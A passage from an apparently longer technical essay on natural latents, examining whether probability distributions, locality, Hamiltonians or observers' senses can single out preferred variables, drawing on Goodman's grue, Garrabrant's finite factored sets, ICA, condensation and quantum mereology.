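Physicists have studied a similar problem for closed quantum systems. *Maximally and minimally correlated states attainable within a closed evolving system* (Jevtic, Jennings and Rudolph, 2011) examines how far the correlation between two parts can change while the entropy of the whole stays fixed. For two parts with d levels each, the maximum mutual information is 2 log d − H, where H is the entropy of the whole. This matches the limit above, since the two parts have d² joint states. A quantum transformation can always reach this maximum, but the coin example shows that a classical recoding sometimes cannot.

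The minimum is closer to the classical problem because, as Jevtic and colleagues prove, some rearrangement of the state's probabilities in a table always achieves it. For two two-level systems, the best rearrangement lists the probabilities in decreasing order, row by row, as in the table of the two coins. For a two-level and a three-level system, the physicists reduce the 720 possible orders to five candidates. For two four-level systems, about 12,000 candidates remain, and it was unclear whether there was an efficient way to choose among them.

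### Whether copying is the problem

Because f(W) only repeats information already in W, adding a two-valued f(W) as a second variable doubles the number of combinations without changing the entropy. The limit therefore allows one more shared bit. A rule against this kind of repetition sounds reasonable, but banning all repetition would exclude every informative natural latent, because redundancy requires each observable to determine the latent.

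A proper factorization can also have the same effect as the construction if the system has a spare variable. Suppose f(W) is 0 or 1, and the system includes a lamp, R, which could be on (1) but is always off (0). We can replace R with R xor f(W). This change is one-to-one on every combination of W and R, including those in which the lamp is on. Since the lamp is always off, the new variable equals f(W), which is now an exact natural latent over the pair. The copied bit at the start of this section is the simplest case.

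Even if the lamp is on one time in a hundred, independently of W, the new variable shares 0.92 bits with W when f(W) is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The limit also depends on whether we list the lamp. Including a lamp that is always off doubles |S| and raises the limit by 1 bit without telling us anything new about the rest of the system.

A continuous system does not need a spare variable. Given two quantities with a continuous joint distribution and any yes-or-no fact about them that is neither certain nor impossible, we can apply Darmois's method separately to the states where the fact holds and to those where it does not. We spread the first group evenly over the square where both new coordinates lie between 0 and 1, and the second over the square where both lie between −1 and 0. The result resembles the evenly scattered particles. Both coordinates are positive if the fact holds and negative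 if it doesn't, and they are otherwise independent, so the fact is an exact natural latent over them.

For example, suppose the two quantities are the wavelength of light an emerald mainly reflects and the exact time someone examines it. One pair of new coordinates makes "green" an exact natural latent, and another pair does the same for "grue". Neither pair includes a variable that merely states whether the emerald is green or grue. Most people would still find these coordinates more contrived than the positions of two particles, because each position describes a different object.

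## Whether the probability distribution can select its own variables

Most people would reject coordinates designed to make "grue" a natural latent, but the mediation and redundancy conditions do not rule them out. Wentworth and Lorell define natural latents over observables that the agents already have. A more ambitious theory would start with only a system's possible states and their probabilities, and derive the variables from those. This is possible for some distributions, and it can favour colour and date over grueness and date. But a person who expects late emeralds to be blue would derive grueness by the same method.

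### Permutations that preserve probabilities

A permutation σ rearranges the states of a system one-to-one. Suppose every state s has the same probability as σ(s). For any variable X, we can define a permuted variable Xσ, whose value in state s is the value that X has in state σ(s). Then, for any X and Y,

P(Xσ = x, Yσ = y) = P(X = x, Y = y),

because σ matches the states on the left one-to-one with equally probable states on the right. The same is true of any number of variables. Every entropy, and so every error of a natural latent, has the same value for the permuted variables as for the originals. A criterion that uses only probabilities must therefore rate the two sets of variables equally.

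Unlike the earlier comparison of P and P′, this one keeps the distribution fixed and changes the variables. With two independent fair coins, for example, all four outcomes have probability 1/4. Swapping TH and TT leaves the first coin, X, unchanged and turns the second coin, Y, into M, which indicates whether the coins match. Therefore, no calculation from the probabilities can give a reason to describe the system by X and Y instead of X and M.

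If k states have the same probability, we can rearrange them in k! ways without changing the distribution.

| System | Probabilities of the possible states | Permutations that preserve them |
|---|---|---|
| Separate coins | Four of 1/4 | 24 |
| Leaning coins | Two of 3/8, two of 1/8 | 4 |
| Two suits from one pack | Eight of 1/8 | 40,320 |
| Any four states with different probabilities | All different | 1 |

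For the leaning coins, the four permutations can exchange X and Y, but they never turn either coin into M. We can therefore distinguish the pair X and Y, which share 0.19 bits, from the pair X and M, which share none. But we can't distinguish the pair X and M from the pair Y and M, so we can't tell from the probabilities which coin the person tossed and which one they laid down to match it.

In the card game, we could swap the deal "hearts, diamonds" with the deal "spades, clubs". No player could read the permuted suits from one card, but they have an exact natural latent with 1 bit of entropy, just as the real suits do.

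Continuous systems have even more freedom, since no single state has a positive probability that could set it apart. Let U and V be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and replace V with the fractional part of U + V. For any fixed U, this shifts V by U and wraps it round at 1, so the new variable is still uniform and independent of U. The transform to independence in the previous section turns any continuous pair, such as height and weight, into a U and V of this kind. We can apply that transform, shift V, and convert back. A person at the 30th percentile for height, and at the 50th for weight among people of that height, keeps the same height and gets the weight at the 80th percentile for that height. The new "weight" has the same joint distribution with height as real weight does.

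If a system has finitely many states, all with different probabilities, the only permutation that preserves those probabilities is the one that moves nothing. The argument then doesn't rule out a criterion that singles out one set of variables, but far too many criteria can do this. We can identify every state by its probability rank, so "the variable that groups the most probable state with the least probable one" is defined in purely probabilistic terms. Definitions like this could select any factorization. We still need a reason to choose one criterion over another, and the usual choice is independence.

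### Colour, date and grueness

An emerald of unknown history has four possible states: green and early, green and late, blue and early, or blue and late. These states have exactly three nontrivial factorizations: colour with date, colour with grueness, and grueness with date. The table gives the mutual information between the variables in each pair, in bits, assuming that colour and date are independent.

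| Distribution | Colour and date | Colour and grueness | Grueness and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half green, half early | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% green, half early | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 90% green, 80% early | 0 | 0.10 | 0.36 |

If colour and date both have even chances, any two of colour, date and grueness are independent. If 90% of the stones are green but the date is still even, grueness depends on date but not on colour. A grue stone is either early and green, with probability 0.45, or late and blue, with probability 0.05, so it is 90% likely to be green, the same as for stones in general. Independence singles out colour and date only when both have uneven chances.

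Yeredor (2010) proves the general rule in *Independent Component Analysis Over Galois Fields*. If u (the date) and v (the colour) are independent bits and neither is constant, then v is independent of u xor v if and only if u is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Yeredor also shows that independent bits mixed by xor in an unknown way can be recovered if and only if none of them is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

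One of Yeredor's methods searches for the combinations with the least entropy. It works because the xor of two independent, unevenly split bits has more entropy than either bit. In the last row of the table, colour has 0.47 bits of entropy, date has 0.72 and grueness has 0.83, so the two variables with the least entropy are colour and date. This procedure uses no colour words and doesn't depend on which definitions mention a date. It can therefore distinguish colour from grueness in this distribution, even though Goodman was right that we can define either pair of colour words in terms of the other.

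The difference can be very small. If 90% of the emeralds are green and 51% are early, colour and grueness share only about 0.0001 bits of mutual information. On average, it would take about 100,000 emeralds to provide 10 bits of evidence that the two variables are not independent.

A bigger difficulty is that the procedure requires probabilities for late stones. Suppose Alice thinks that 90% of emeralds are green whatever their date, and Bob thinks that 90% are grue whatever their date. Both expect 80% of stones to be early.

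| State | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Green, early | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Blue, early | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Green, late | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Blue, late | 0.02 | 0.18 |

For Bob, grueness has 0.47 bits of entropy, date has 0.72 and colour has 0.83, so the search for low entropy selects grueness and date. Swapping the colours of late stones turns Alice's distribution into Bob's, so any criterion that uses only probabilities and selects colour and date for Alice must select grueness and date for Bob. As before, examining stones before t cannot settle their disagreement.

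### Adding a camera and a clock

The defence of colour in the previous section was that we can tell a thing's colour in a lit basement without knowing the time. This partly means that learning the date doesn't change our opinion about the colour, which is again the independence of colour and date. But it also concerns instruments, which the four states don't include.

Suppose colour and date are both evenly split, so that all three factorizations give independent pairs. Suppose also that there is a camera whose reading, "green" or "blue", is right 90% of the time, and a clock that is right 99% of the time. The camera's reading has 0.53 bits of mutual information with colour and none with grueness, so colour seems to have a clear advantage.

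However, the camera's reading is also a variable, so we can redefine it. If we replace colour with grueness and the camera's reading with the reading xor the date, the new reading matches grueness exactly when the old one matched colour. This change permutes the 16 combined states and preserves every probability. The instruments therefore give us a reason to prefer colour only if we treat the camera's actual reading as given. That is reasonable, because people see the reading and not its xor with the date, but it means taking some variables from the observer's situation instead of deriving them from probabilities.

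### Finite factored sets

Garrabrant tries to avoid relying on given variables altogether. He objects that Judea Pearl's method of causal inference starts from variables that someone has already chosen. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom, for instance, may reason from the wrong variables. Applying Pearl's basic method to every variable that could be defined on the states wouldn't solve this problem, because many of these variables are functions of each other, and the method can't infer an order among variables related in this way.

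Garrabrant's alternative is the finite factored set, which is a finite set of states together with a factorization of it. The variables in the factorization are its factors. Three definitions build on them:

- **History:** the history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that is enough to determine its value.
- **Orthogonality:** two variables are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common.
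- **Time:** X is before Y if the history of X is contained in the history of Y and is smaller.

*Finite Factored Sets*, the edited transcript of a talk by Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates these definitions with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a fixed rule. The factors are the cells' initial states. A cell's state after one step depends on nine of them, and its state after two steps depends on 25. The first history is a subset of the second, so the earlier state is before the later one in the new sense as well as the ordinary one.

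If colour and date are the factors of an emerald's four states, the history of colour contains only colour, and the history of grueness contains both factors, so colour comes before grueness. If grueness and date are the factors instead, grueness comes before colour. Because the order depends on the factorization, Garrabrant looks for conclusions that hold whatever the factors are.

The evidence consists of facts about which variables are orthogonal. Garrabrant proves that two variables are orthogonal if and only if they are independent under every distribution that makes the factors independent of each other. An observed independence is therefore a sign of orthogonality, unless it is a coincidence of the particular probabilities. Suppose we observe that colour and date are independent and that neither is constant. The inference then takes three steps:

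1. Grueness and date together determine colour, so every factor in the history of colour is in the history of grueness or of date.
2. Colour and date are orthogonal, so none of those factors is in the history of date. The whole history of colour is therefore in the history of grueness.
3. By the same reasoning, the whole history of date is in the history of grueness. It contains at least one factor, because date isn't constant, and colour's history doesn't include that factor. The history of grueness is therefore larger than that of colour.

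Colour thus comes before grueness in every factored set that fits the evidence. Pearl's method can't infer an order from two variables alone, because it doesn't include their xor as a third variable. Garrabrant applies the result to concepts as well as time, taking colour to be more primitive and grueness to be derived from it. He hopes the theory will weaken the claim that blue and grue can't be distinguished, much as Pearl weakened the claim that correlation can't reveal causation. He counts this among his more speculative ideas.

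The factored set can have more states than anyone observes. One of Garrabrant's examples has three observed bits. The first bit is independent of whether the first two match, and the third depends on the earlier bits only through the second. He infers that the first bit comes before the second and the second comes before the third. His model has a hidden factor with three values, which set the third bit to 0, set it to 1 or copy it from the second bit. The model therefore has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 underlying states for eight observed ones.

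Hidden states are useful because factorizations of the observed states can be scarce or far too numerous. A set with a prime number of states has only the trivial factorization. If two coins never both land tails and we leave out that outcome, three states remain, and the coins can't be factors of them. Eight states have 1,681 factorizations, including 840 into a two-valued and a four-valued variable and 840 into three two-valued variables. Allowing hidden states makes the number of possible models infinite. Garrabrant doesn't know whether a computer could always decide if one variable must come before another, because there is no known limit on the size of the models it would have to check.

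### Coincidental independence

The inference can go wrong when probabilities are even. With the leaning coins, X and Y are each independent of M, which implies both that X is before Y and that Y is before X. No factored set satisfies both, because M would have to be constant. The emeralds that are 90% green and evenly split between early and late cause the same problem.

Such cases are easy to produce. For example, we could ask whether each child in a group is taller than the median and whether each is older than the median. Each answer is independent of whether the two answers match, however strongly height and age are related, because both questions split the group in half. Someone who noticed only one of these two independences would infer an order from it. Garrabrant acknowledges that his theory has no reasonable way to handle four equally likely states, and he doesn't yet have a full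 theory for infinite sets of states.

Even where the inference works, it relies on the distribution. For Bob, grueness and date are independent, so grueness is before colour. The method also assumes that the basic variables are independent. In the interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Garrabrant tells Filan that there is nothing real about variables "beyond their information content". When inferring from statistics, he mostly thinks of factors as independent sources of randomness.

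Independent factors share no information, so they can't themselves serve as observables with an informative natural latent. In the card game, suitable factors are the colour of the pack, the first player's draw within it and the second player's draw within it. Each suit has two of these factors in its history, and the natural latent is the one that both histories contain. The factors therefore explain why the colour of the pack is natural over the suits, but they give us no reason to use the suits as observables. And since the eight deals are equally likely, we can't even use their probabilities to choose the factors.

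### Unmixing independent sources

Statisticians face a similar problem when they have only mixtures of the signals they want. If two people speak at once in a room with two microphones, each microphone records a weighted sum of their voices. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover the voices by finding combinations of the recordings that are independent of each other.

Real-valued sources can be recovered from their linear mixtures if at most one source is Gaussian, the standard condition given by Yeredor. Independence then determines the sources, apart from their order and scale, by the Darmois–Skitovich theorem from the previous section.

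For the two particles on a line, choosing the less dependent pair of variables favours the positions only if we already know which side the particles are on. Within either side, the positions are independent and not Gaussian, whereas the centre of mass and the separation share 0.44 bits. If we don't know the side, the positions share 1 bit, while the centre and separation still share 0.44. The search would then choose the centre and separation, and discard the description in which the side is a natural latent. Selecting variables for independence can therefore remove the shared information that natural latents are meant to explain.

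The guarantee also fails if we allow nonlinear mixtures. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence then leaves infinitely many solutions. For example, we can take two independent continuous sources and rescale each separately so that it becomes a standard Gaussian. We can then rotate the axes by 30 degrees, which leaves the joint distribution unchanged, and reverse the rescaling. The new pair has the same joint distribution as the original pair, but each new variable is a function of both original sources. For well-behaved sources this redefinition is smooth, so requiring smoothness does not exclude it.

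In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues applied the permutation argument to continuous variables in their work on disentanglement, the attempt to train a machine-learning model whose internal variables each track one underlying factor, such as an object's size or position. They proved that, for any two or more independent continuous factors, infinitely many one-to-one redefinitions mix all of the factors together and leave their joint distribution the same. The original factors and the mixed ones can generate the same data, so without further assumptions the data can't determine whether a method has found the factors or a mixture of them.

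### Comparing several distributions

Observing the same variables under different conditions can restore uniqueness. Suppose two mines produce emeralds, and we assume the right variables are independent within each mine.

| Mine | Colour and date share | Colour and grueness share | Grueness and date share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: 90% green, half early | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Second: half green, 80% early | 0 bits | 0.28 bits | 0 bits |

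Each mine alone leaves two candidate pairs of variables, but only colour and date are independent in both mines. The permutation argument no longer applies, because a permutation would have to preserve each state's probability in both mines, and no two states have the same pair of probabilities.

Recent theorems use this kind of variation. Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, prove that if classes are diverse enough, one can identify hidden concepts without assuming their type or the form of their relations. If the classes aren't diverse enough to identify every concept, comparisons between particular classes can still identify some. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, note that existing guarantees mostly apply to one type of model at a time. They offer a single framework for studying both how variation across observed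 conditions reveals the hidden structure and how that structure determines what will happen under unobserved conditions.

Goodman's riddle is a case of the question about unobserved conditions. If the two mines had supplied only early stones, the variation between them would not help us choose between a model in which the date makes no difference to the share of green stones and one in which it makes no difference to the share of grue stones. Both models fit early stones from any number of mines.

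Binary data make identification particularly difficult. Hyttinen, Barin Pacela and Hyvärinen (2022), in *Binary independent component analysis*, study continuous sources observed only through yes-or-no measurements. Reducing the measurements to two values essentially destroys the non-Gaussian features that ordinary ICA relies on, so they assume instead that the sources' statistics change across the data. They prove that even then, a small number of observed variables isn't enough to identify the model.

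Other assumptions concern how concepts produce the data. In *Interaction Asymmetry*, Brady and colleagues (2025) study autoencoders, neural networks that compress data and then reconstruct them. They argue on theoretical grounds for penalizing both the capacity of the compressed description and the interactions between concepts during reconstruction. On artificial images of objects, a model trained this way separated the objects about as well as models with more explicit built-in assumptions about them. The method still needs given variables, because the images already come as pixels. Physical locality is another possible source of given variables.

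### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation divides shared information more finely than natural latents do. *Condensation and relevance* contrasts it with compression, which makes a description short but mixes all the information together. Condensation also aims for a short description, but sorts the information into separate pieces, so that answering a typical question requires only a few of them.

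*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* describes models that can have one latent for each subset of the observables, holding information that contributes to exactly the observables in that subset. A subset's score is the sum of the conditional entropies of all latents that contribute to at least one of its members, with each latent conditioned on those that contribute to larger sets containing its own set. This score can't be lower than the joint entropy of the observables in the subset. A condensation is perfect if every subset's score equals that joint entropy.

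The summary's main example is a sequence of 36 points on a plane, in four clusters that form two groups. A good condensation has a latent for each cluster's centre, one for each group's centre and one for the shape that all the clusters share. The scores are close to the minimum because a single point shows fairly accurately where its cluster is.

Condensation also covers a case that natural latents don't. When a fair coin A, a copy of A and an unrelated coin B are three separate observables, they have no exact natural latent, but they do have a perfect condensation. One latent holds A and contributes to the first two observables, and another holds B and contributes only to the third. According to the summary, we can turn any natural latent into a condensation with at most twice the error, and the theorem about two natural latents determining each other is a special case of a theorem about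 condensations.

However, condensation takes its observables as given. The summary starts from a distribution over a set of observation variables, and *Research directions in condensation* defines its latents relative to the variables of an existing model. A mixing redefinition can therefore destroy a condensation. If we replace the copy of A in the three-coin example with A xor B, any two of the new observables are independent, so no informative latent can be determined from more than one of them. A perfect condensation would have to give each observable its own bit, for a total of 3 bits, but the joint entropy is only 2, so this description has no perfect condensation.

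Like natural latents, condensation doesn't separate concepts that contribute to the same observables. If all the emeralds from a mine share a colour and a clarity, one latent holds both.

*Research directions in condensation* suggests a variant that uses more structure. Suppose each observable is the colour of a point in a scene, and a latent describes the shape of a region. Many points close together reveal less about the shape than the same number spread out. The variant therefore adds a relation that specifies when one set of observables almost contains another, for instance when every point in the second lies near some point in the first. The theorems hold for whichever relation we choose, but they don't explain where it comes from. The paper says it would be more satisfying if the relation were itself approximately unique.

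### Structure shared across hypotheses

Another idea, raised in discussions of natural latents, is to look for what an agent's hypotheses have in common. An agent usually considers many hypotheses about its surroundings, and a concept might be information or computation that recurs in a wide variety of them. For example, hypotheses about how many trees are in a forest differ in the number, but all of them involve the concept of a tree. With this approach, nobody would need to divide the data into observables first.

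One objection is that the concept of a tree probably belongs to a single, more general hypothesis, from which the detailed hypotheses inherit it. If so, generating many detailed hypotheses and searching for their common parts could be a slow and perhaps unreliable way to find concepts. A defender can reply that an adequate search would recover the general hypothesis along with the concept.

The permutation argument raises a further problem for green and grue. Suppose an agent gives each distribution over emeralds that it considers the same weight as the distribution that swaps the colours of late stones. The swap then leaves the set of hypotheses and their weights unchanged, so the hypotheses share any probabilistic structure in terms of grueness that they share in terms of colour.

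To favour colour, the agent must give the hypotheses unequal weights. Weighting them by program length would do this, but the choice of programming language would then determine whether a search for shared computation finds colour or grueness.

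## Physical locality and agreement across many choices of parts

Probabilities alone often can't single out one set of variables, so a defender of natural latents needs another reason to prefer the usual ones. Wentworth has offered two. The first is locality. Physical things act on their neighbours, so variables should describe small regions of space and time. The second is stability. In many systems, many different choices of parts lead to the same latent, so the exact choice hardly matters.

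### Patches of spacetime

Wentworth appealed to locality in reply to the critique by Jenner, Lang and Chan. He thinks the causal structure of the universe strongly favours dividing it into patches of spacetime. He argues that it makes no sense to use variables that "rotate together" the states of five far-apart patches, and that an evolving agent's senses won't mix such patches by default. We can still choose how to describe the state inside each patch, but this only relabels the state, so it doesn't affect the latents.

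In Jenner's restatement of the argument, any reasonable change of variables breaks down into local changes, each involving only a few variables, and such local changes are harmless. Jenner was tentatively sceptical of both steps. Describing a large number of particles by their centre of mass and each particle's displacement from it seems very reasonable, yet the centre of mass depends on every particle, however far apart they are.

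Local changes of variables can also lose information. One definition that Jenner and his co-authors examined keeps whatever information survives when we redraw a few variables at random, given the rest. Suppose four coins all lie the same way up, and we redraw three at a time. The remaining coin still shows the common side, so that information survives. Now suppose we replace the second coin with a variable that indicates whether it matches the first. This change involves only two variables, fewer than the three we redraw. But the new variable always has the value "same", so if we redraw the other three given only that one, we lose the common side.

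Wentworth's original results concerned infinite systems, where losing one copy out of infinitely many makes no difference. Jenner wanted a theory that also covers finite systems, and pointed out that many local changes to overlapping neighbourhoods can add up to one involving a great many variables.

A row of 1,000 coins, all lying the same way up, shows how this can eliminate a natural latent. Working from right to left, we replace each coin with a variable recording whether it matches its left neighbour, and leave the leftmost coin unchanged. Before the change, the two halves of the row share 1 bit of information, and the common side is a natural latent. Afterwards, the right half consists of 500 variables that always have the value "same", so the halves share no information and the only natural latent is a constant. Larger patches don't help, because only a patch that includes the leftmost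 coin contains any information about the common side.

No variable in the new description combines distant coins, so a ban on rotating distant patches together doesn't exclude that description. But translating back is not local, because we need the first coin and all 999 matches to work out the last coin.

We could therefore require locality in both directions, so that each new variable depends only on old variables within r places of it, and each old variable only on new variables within r places. If every old patch of length L determines a latent, then every new patch of length L + 2r does too, because it determines the old patch in its middle. If old patches are independent given the latent whenever they are far enough apart, so are new patches with an extra gap of 2r between them. Wentworth is right, under this condition, that the change of description doesn't matter.

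However, the condition is symmetric. It shows that sides and matches are not interchangeable descriptions, but it doesn't determine which to use. Someone who started with matches would regard the side of the last coin as the contrived variable, because it depends on all 1,000 of their basic variables.

Locality excludes some strange variables, but it allows grue and gives no reason to prefer colour to grueness. An emerald's colour and the reading of a clock beside it belong to the same patch. If each patch is a single observable, replacing colour with grueness only relabels the patch's possible values, as it did for the records of colour and date.

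### Whether the laws of motion determine the parts

A natural reply is that the laws of physics determine what counts as a neighbour. Under the right description, each thing interacts directly with only a few others, whereas a wrong description makes it appear to interact with many. Physicists have studied whether this locality is enough to recover the parts of a quantum system.

A quantum state is a vector in a space called a Hilbert space, and an operator called the Hamiltonian determines how the state changes. A tensor product structure divides the space into subsystems, much as a factorization divides the state of a classical system into variables. *Realism and Ontology in Quantum Mechanics and String Theory* (2025) points out that we already know a system's parts if we build it by combining subsystems, but if we start with the whole, we are not given a division into parts.

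Cotler, Penington and Ranard (2017), in *Locality from the Spectrum*, ask whether the Hamiltonian can supply that choice. Without a preferred basis, Hamiltonians differ only in their spectrum, the list of the system's possible energies. They look for a division of the system that makes the Hamiltonian k-local, meaning that each of its terms involves at most k subsystems. Changes within a subsystem and renumbering of the subsystems don't count as new divisions.

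Most Hamiltonians have no such division. Ten two-level systems (qubits) have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 energies, whereas a 2-local Hamiltonian on them has only

1 + (10 × 3) + (45 × 9) = 436

adjustable numbers, so almost no list of energies can come from one. But when a local description does exist, Cotler and colleagues argue that it is almost always unique. They prove that if even one Hamiltonian in a given class has a unique local description, almost all the others in that class do too. They then looked for examples by computer. In 1,000 trials with random Hamiltonians for chains of seven qubits, a search for other local Hamiltonians with the same energies found only equivalent versions of the original.

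A famous exception, the one-dimensional quantum Ising model, resembles the row of coins. It describes a row of tiny magnets in which neighbours tend to align and a sideways field tends to flip individual magnets. We can redescribe the row using variables that indicate whether neighbouring magnets match. Apart from some terms at the ends of the row, the Hamiltonian then has the same form, with the strengths of the neighbour interaction and the field exchanged. Both descriptions are local, although the variables of one are not local in terms of the other, so we can't use the locality of the interactions to decide whether to describe the system by magnets or by matches.

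Approximate locality is also much less selective than exact locality. *Quantum mereology and subsystems from the spectrum* (2024) reports that 2-local Hamiltonians can reproduce random spectra with an error that shrinks exponentially as the system grows. Even systems whose Hamiltonians have no special structure may therefore have an approximately local description.

A more basic objection applies even when the local description is unique in Cotler and colleagues' sense. Stoica (2024), in *Does the Hamiltonian determine the tensor product structure and the 3d space?*, observes that a Hamiltonian has many symmetries, which are transformations of the state space that leave the Hamiltonian unchanged. Applying one of them to the subsystems generally gives different subsystems, but the Hamiltonian has exactly the same form in terms of the new ones. No rule based only on the Hamiltonian can therefore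 select one set over the other. This is the permutation argument applied to a law of motion instead of a probability distribution.

For example, we can define ten new qubits by what the ten old ones will be doing an hour from now. The law will be the same in an hour, so it has the same form for the new qubits as for the old. But if the qubits interact, each new one can depend on the present states of many old ones. We could also describe a gas by the positions and velocities its molecules will have an hour from now. The law would look just as local as before, although each variable would depend on molecules that are now far apart.

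If the ten qubits have 1,024 different energies, the symmetries of the Hamiltonian form a family with 1,024 continuous parameters. At most 11 of those parameters can leave the division into qubits unchanged, so choosing a division requires fixing at least 1,013 more numbers. An earlier critique, *Why the Hamilton operator alone is not enough* (2009), found more than one physically reasonable division of a simple two-dimensional system.

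These results don't contradict Cotler and colleagues' uniqueness claim, because Cotler and colleagues treat two divisions as equivalent if the Hamiltonian has the same form under both. Stoica (2026), in *Comment on "On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory"*, therefore interprets their result as showing that the local form of the law is unique, not the division into subsystems. According to Stoica, Ranard agreed that "unique" and "unique up to an equivalence" are different claims.

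The difference matters physically because of entanglement, a quantum form of dependence between subsystems. For any two divisions, there is a state whose parts are entangled under one but not the other. Natural latents raise the same problem, because the amount of information the parts share determines whether there is anything for a latent to explain. We can't learn from the form of the law which things in the world it relates.

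### Adding the current state

The Hamiltonian alone does not settle how to divide a system into subsystems, but adding the current state might. *Wave packets from the spectrum* (2026) suggests using both because entanglement is a property of the state. Soulas, Franzmann and Di Biagio (2025), in *On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory*, construct a unique division from the Hamiltonian, the state and a list of how entangled each subsystem is in every possible state. They argue that uniqueness in physics is relational, because transforming the Hamiltonian, the state and the subsystems together leaves the predictions the same and so changes nothing physical.

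Stoica objects that we can write such a list for any division. Choosing the list amounts to choosing the division, so the list doesn't explain the division, just as entering the electron's measured mass by hand wouldn't explain why it has that mass. The construction also has trouble accounting for the changes in entanglement that experiments show. The Hamiltonian and the state are related in the same way now as they will be in an hour, so a fixed rule would assign the state the same entanglement at both times.

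Stoica compares the relational view to geometry. Affine geometry deals with straight lines and parallels but not distances or angles, so it treats all triangles as equivalent. Euclidean geometry includes distances, so triangles with different side lengths are not equivalent. The structures a theory takes as basic determine which changes count as mere redescription. For natural latents, those structures are the observables.

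Another approach is to look for subsystems that behave almost classically. *Quantum Mereology* (2020) proposes dividing a system from its environment so that certain states of the system stay robust and do not rapidly become more entangled with the environment. In *A Search for Classical Subsystems in Quantum Worlds*, Adil, Rudolph and colleagues (2024) keep the Hamiltonian fixed and search for divisions, possibly several, that meet a similar criterion. If there are several, requiring classical behaviour reduces the number of candidate divisions but does not pick out just one.

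Cotler and colleagues suggest that people care about local interactions because observers depend on them. Without local interactions, an observer occupying a few subsystems would soon spread over many, and perhaps could not last. This may explain why observers find themselves in a world that looks local. But a symmetry of the Hamiltonian would also carry a localized observer to the transformed subsystems, so the argument again leaves more than one way to divide the system into subsystems. Stoica notes that in practice physicists have inferred the subsystems from what they can measure.

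### Observers with different senses

If measurements determine the variables, observers with different senses may start from different variables. *Abstractions are not Natural* imagines two systems that look at the same scene and are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. Only the first would form a concept of blue. The post argues that when two systems do converge on the same concepts, it is almost entirely because the systems themselves are similar.

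Goals could have the same effect as senses. In another of the post's examples, two players can change the colours of the squares on a six-by-six board. One scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half, and the other for white squares around the rim and black squares in the middle. If both have limited memory, the first would probably develop a concept of the top half and the second a concept of the rim. One reader replied that if the two played on the same board, each would have to predict the other's moves and so would learn both concepts.

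Wentworth answered that observers don't need similar senses to converge on the same concepts, although the more their senses differ, the more capable they have to be. Humans can't see infrared, ultraviolet or radio waves, but all of these became useful concepts as human abilities grew. He expects agents with general abilities to converge even if their goals differ, and would count a failure to do so as evidence against his hypothesis. He thinks agents could avoid the natural concepts, but only by using enormous amounts of computation or data. He also expects the natural concepts to form a discrete set, with less capable agents using only some of them.

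In a separate exchange about gases, Wentworth accepted that natural abstractions depend in part on which states an observer can distinguish. A gas's temperature, pressure and volume summarize what our observations reveal about its later state, but someone with different senses might need a different summary. Someone who cared only about the later position of a single molecule could still do no better than the ordinary summary, because the motion is chaotic and any other prediction would require extremely precise measurements. Wentworth and his interlocutor agreed that new instruments can gradually remove differences between observers. A thermal camera, for example, lets people track states that their eyes can't distinguish.

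This is a good answer to the two-camera example, where one observer lacks information. A creature that could sense grueness but had no clock would be in a similar position, and could recover colour by building one. But an instrument adds variables to an observer's record without determining how to divide the record into parts. Two observers could both have complete information about the row of coins, with one recording sides and the other recording matches. To favour sides, Wentworth has to appeal to the senses that known observers have. An eye receives light from each coin separately, which is a sensible reason to start with sides, but this fact about eyes and light doesn't follow from the mediation and redundancy conditions.

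### Coin flips, magnets and gases

If thousands of different choices of parts all gave the same latent, the choice would matter less, because two people could disagree about the parts and still have the same concept.

Some choices of parts yield no natural latent. Suppose the observables are three single flips of Carol's coin, whose bias is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1. The bias doesn't qualify, because one flip doesn't determine it. Wentworth and Lorell show that no other candidate qualifies either. A latent determined by the first flip has at most 1 bit, so it must be a constant or a copy of that flip. A copy fails because the other flips don't determine the first one, and a constant fails because it leaves the dependence between the flips unexplained.

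Now suppose the observables are two batches of 500 flips each. Either batch determines the bias to within about 0.02, so the bias is approximately natural, apart from the half-bit redundancy error described earlier. The two batches share about 3.4 bits of mutual information, compared with 0.08 bits for two single flips. Wentworth and Lorell accept that the difference between 3 flips and 1,000 is one of degree.

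There are about 10²⁹⁹ ways to divide 1,000 flips into two batches of 500, such as the first half and the second half, or the odd-numbered and even-numbered flips. The bias is the latent for every one of these divisions, with the same errors.

The two-dimensional Ising model, a standard model of a magnet, behaves similarly. Tiny magnets on a square grid each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. If this tendency is weak, distant magnets are nearly independent, and the natural latent is a constant. If it is strong enough, most of the magnets point the same way, and this majority direction is the natural latent over chunks that are large and far apart. Single magnets don't work as parts, because neighbours influence each other in ways that the majority direction doesn't explain.

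Large chunks help with redundancy too. Suppose each magnet agrees with the consensus nine times in ten, and well-separated magnets are independent given the consensus. A single magnet leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the consensus. A majority vote of nine well-separated magnets is wrong about once in 1,100 cases and leaves at most 0.01 bits. We could draw the chunk boundaries in many ways and still get the same latent.

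A gas near equilibrium also has the same latent over many choices of well-separated chunks, but the choice can still matter. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, two pistons containing different gases push against each other until their pressures are equal, though their temperatures may differ. The natural latent over chunks within one piston includes both pressure and temperature, while the natural latent over the two pistons is the pressure alone. The latent is therefore stable across a range of similar choices of parts, but a choice outside that range can lead to a different concept.

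### Dogs and the choice of properties

Wentworth and Lorell extend the idea of stability to categories such as "dog". If each animal is a point in a space with one axis for each measurable property, dogs form a cluster. We can recognize a dog by its face, fur, genome, bark or even collar. If we measure a reasonable variety of properties, we will find roughly the same cluster whichever ones we pick. They conclude that the choice of axes largely doesn't matter.

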